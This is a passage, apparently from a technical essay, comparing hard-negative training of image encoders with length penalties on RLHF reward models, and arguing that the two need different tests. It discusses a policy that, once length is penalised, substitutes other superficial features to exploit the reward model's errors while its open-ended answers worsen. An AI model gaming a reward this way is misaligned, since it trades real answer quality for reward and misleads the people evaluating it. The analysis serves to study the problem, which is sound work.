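
Image encoders trained on harder comparisons learned more about shape and less about colour. In both cases, making one feature less useful led the model to learn more about others, and a developer who measured only the targeted feature would have missed the downside.

But the developer made the comparisons harder to shift the encoder towards shape, so that it would recognise objects. Nobody adds a length penalty to make a model overconfident. Shape was also more useful than the easy feature it replaced, whereas substitution exchanges one superficial feature for another.

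Hard negatives can lead an encoder to drop colour from its vectors, whereas a length penalty lowers the reward for extra words without making the policy less able to write them or to represent the facts. The unchanged MMLU score suggests that the policy kept much of its knowledge even as its open-ended answers got worse.

The two problems also need different tests. A linear readout on a fixed set of pictures can show that an encoder has lost colour information, because the encoder does not affect which pictures it is given. A policy generates its own answers, so a correction can change which of the reward model's errors matter. A fixed test set may contain few answers that reveal those errors.
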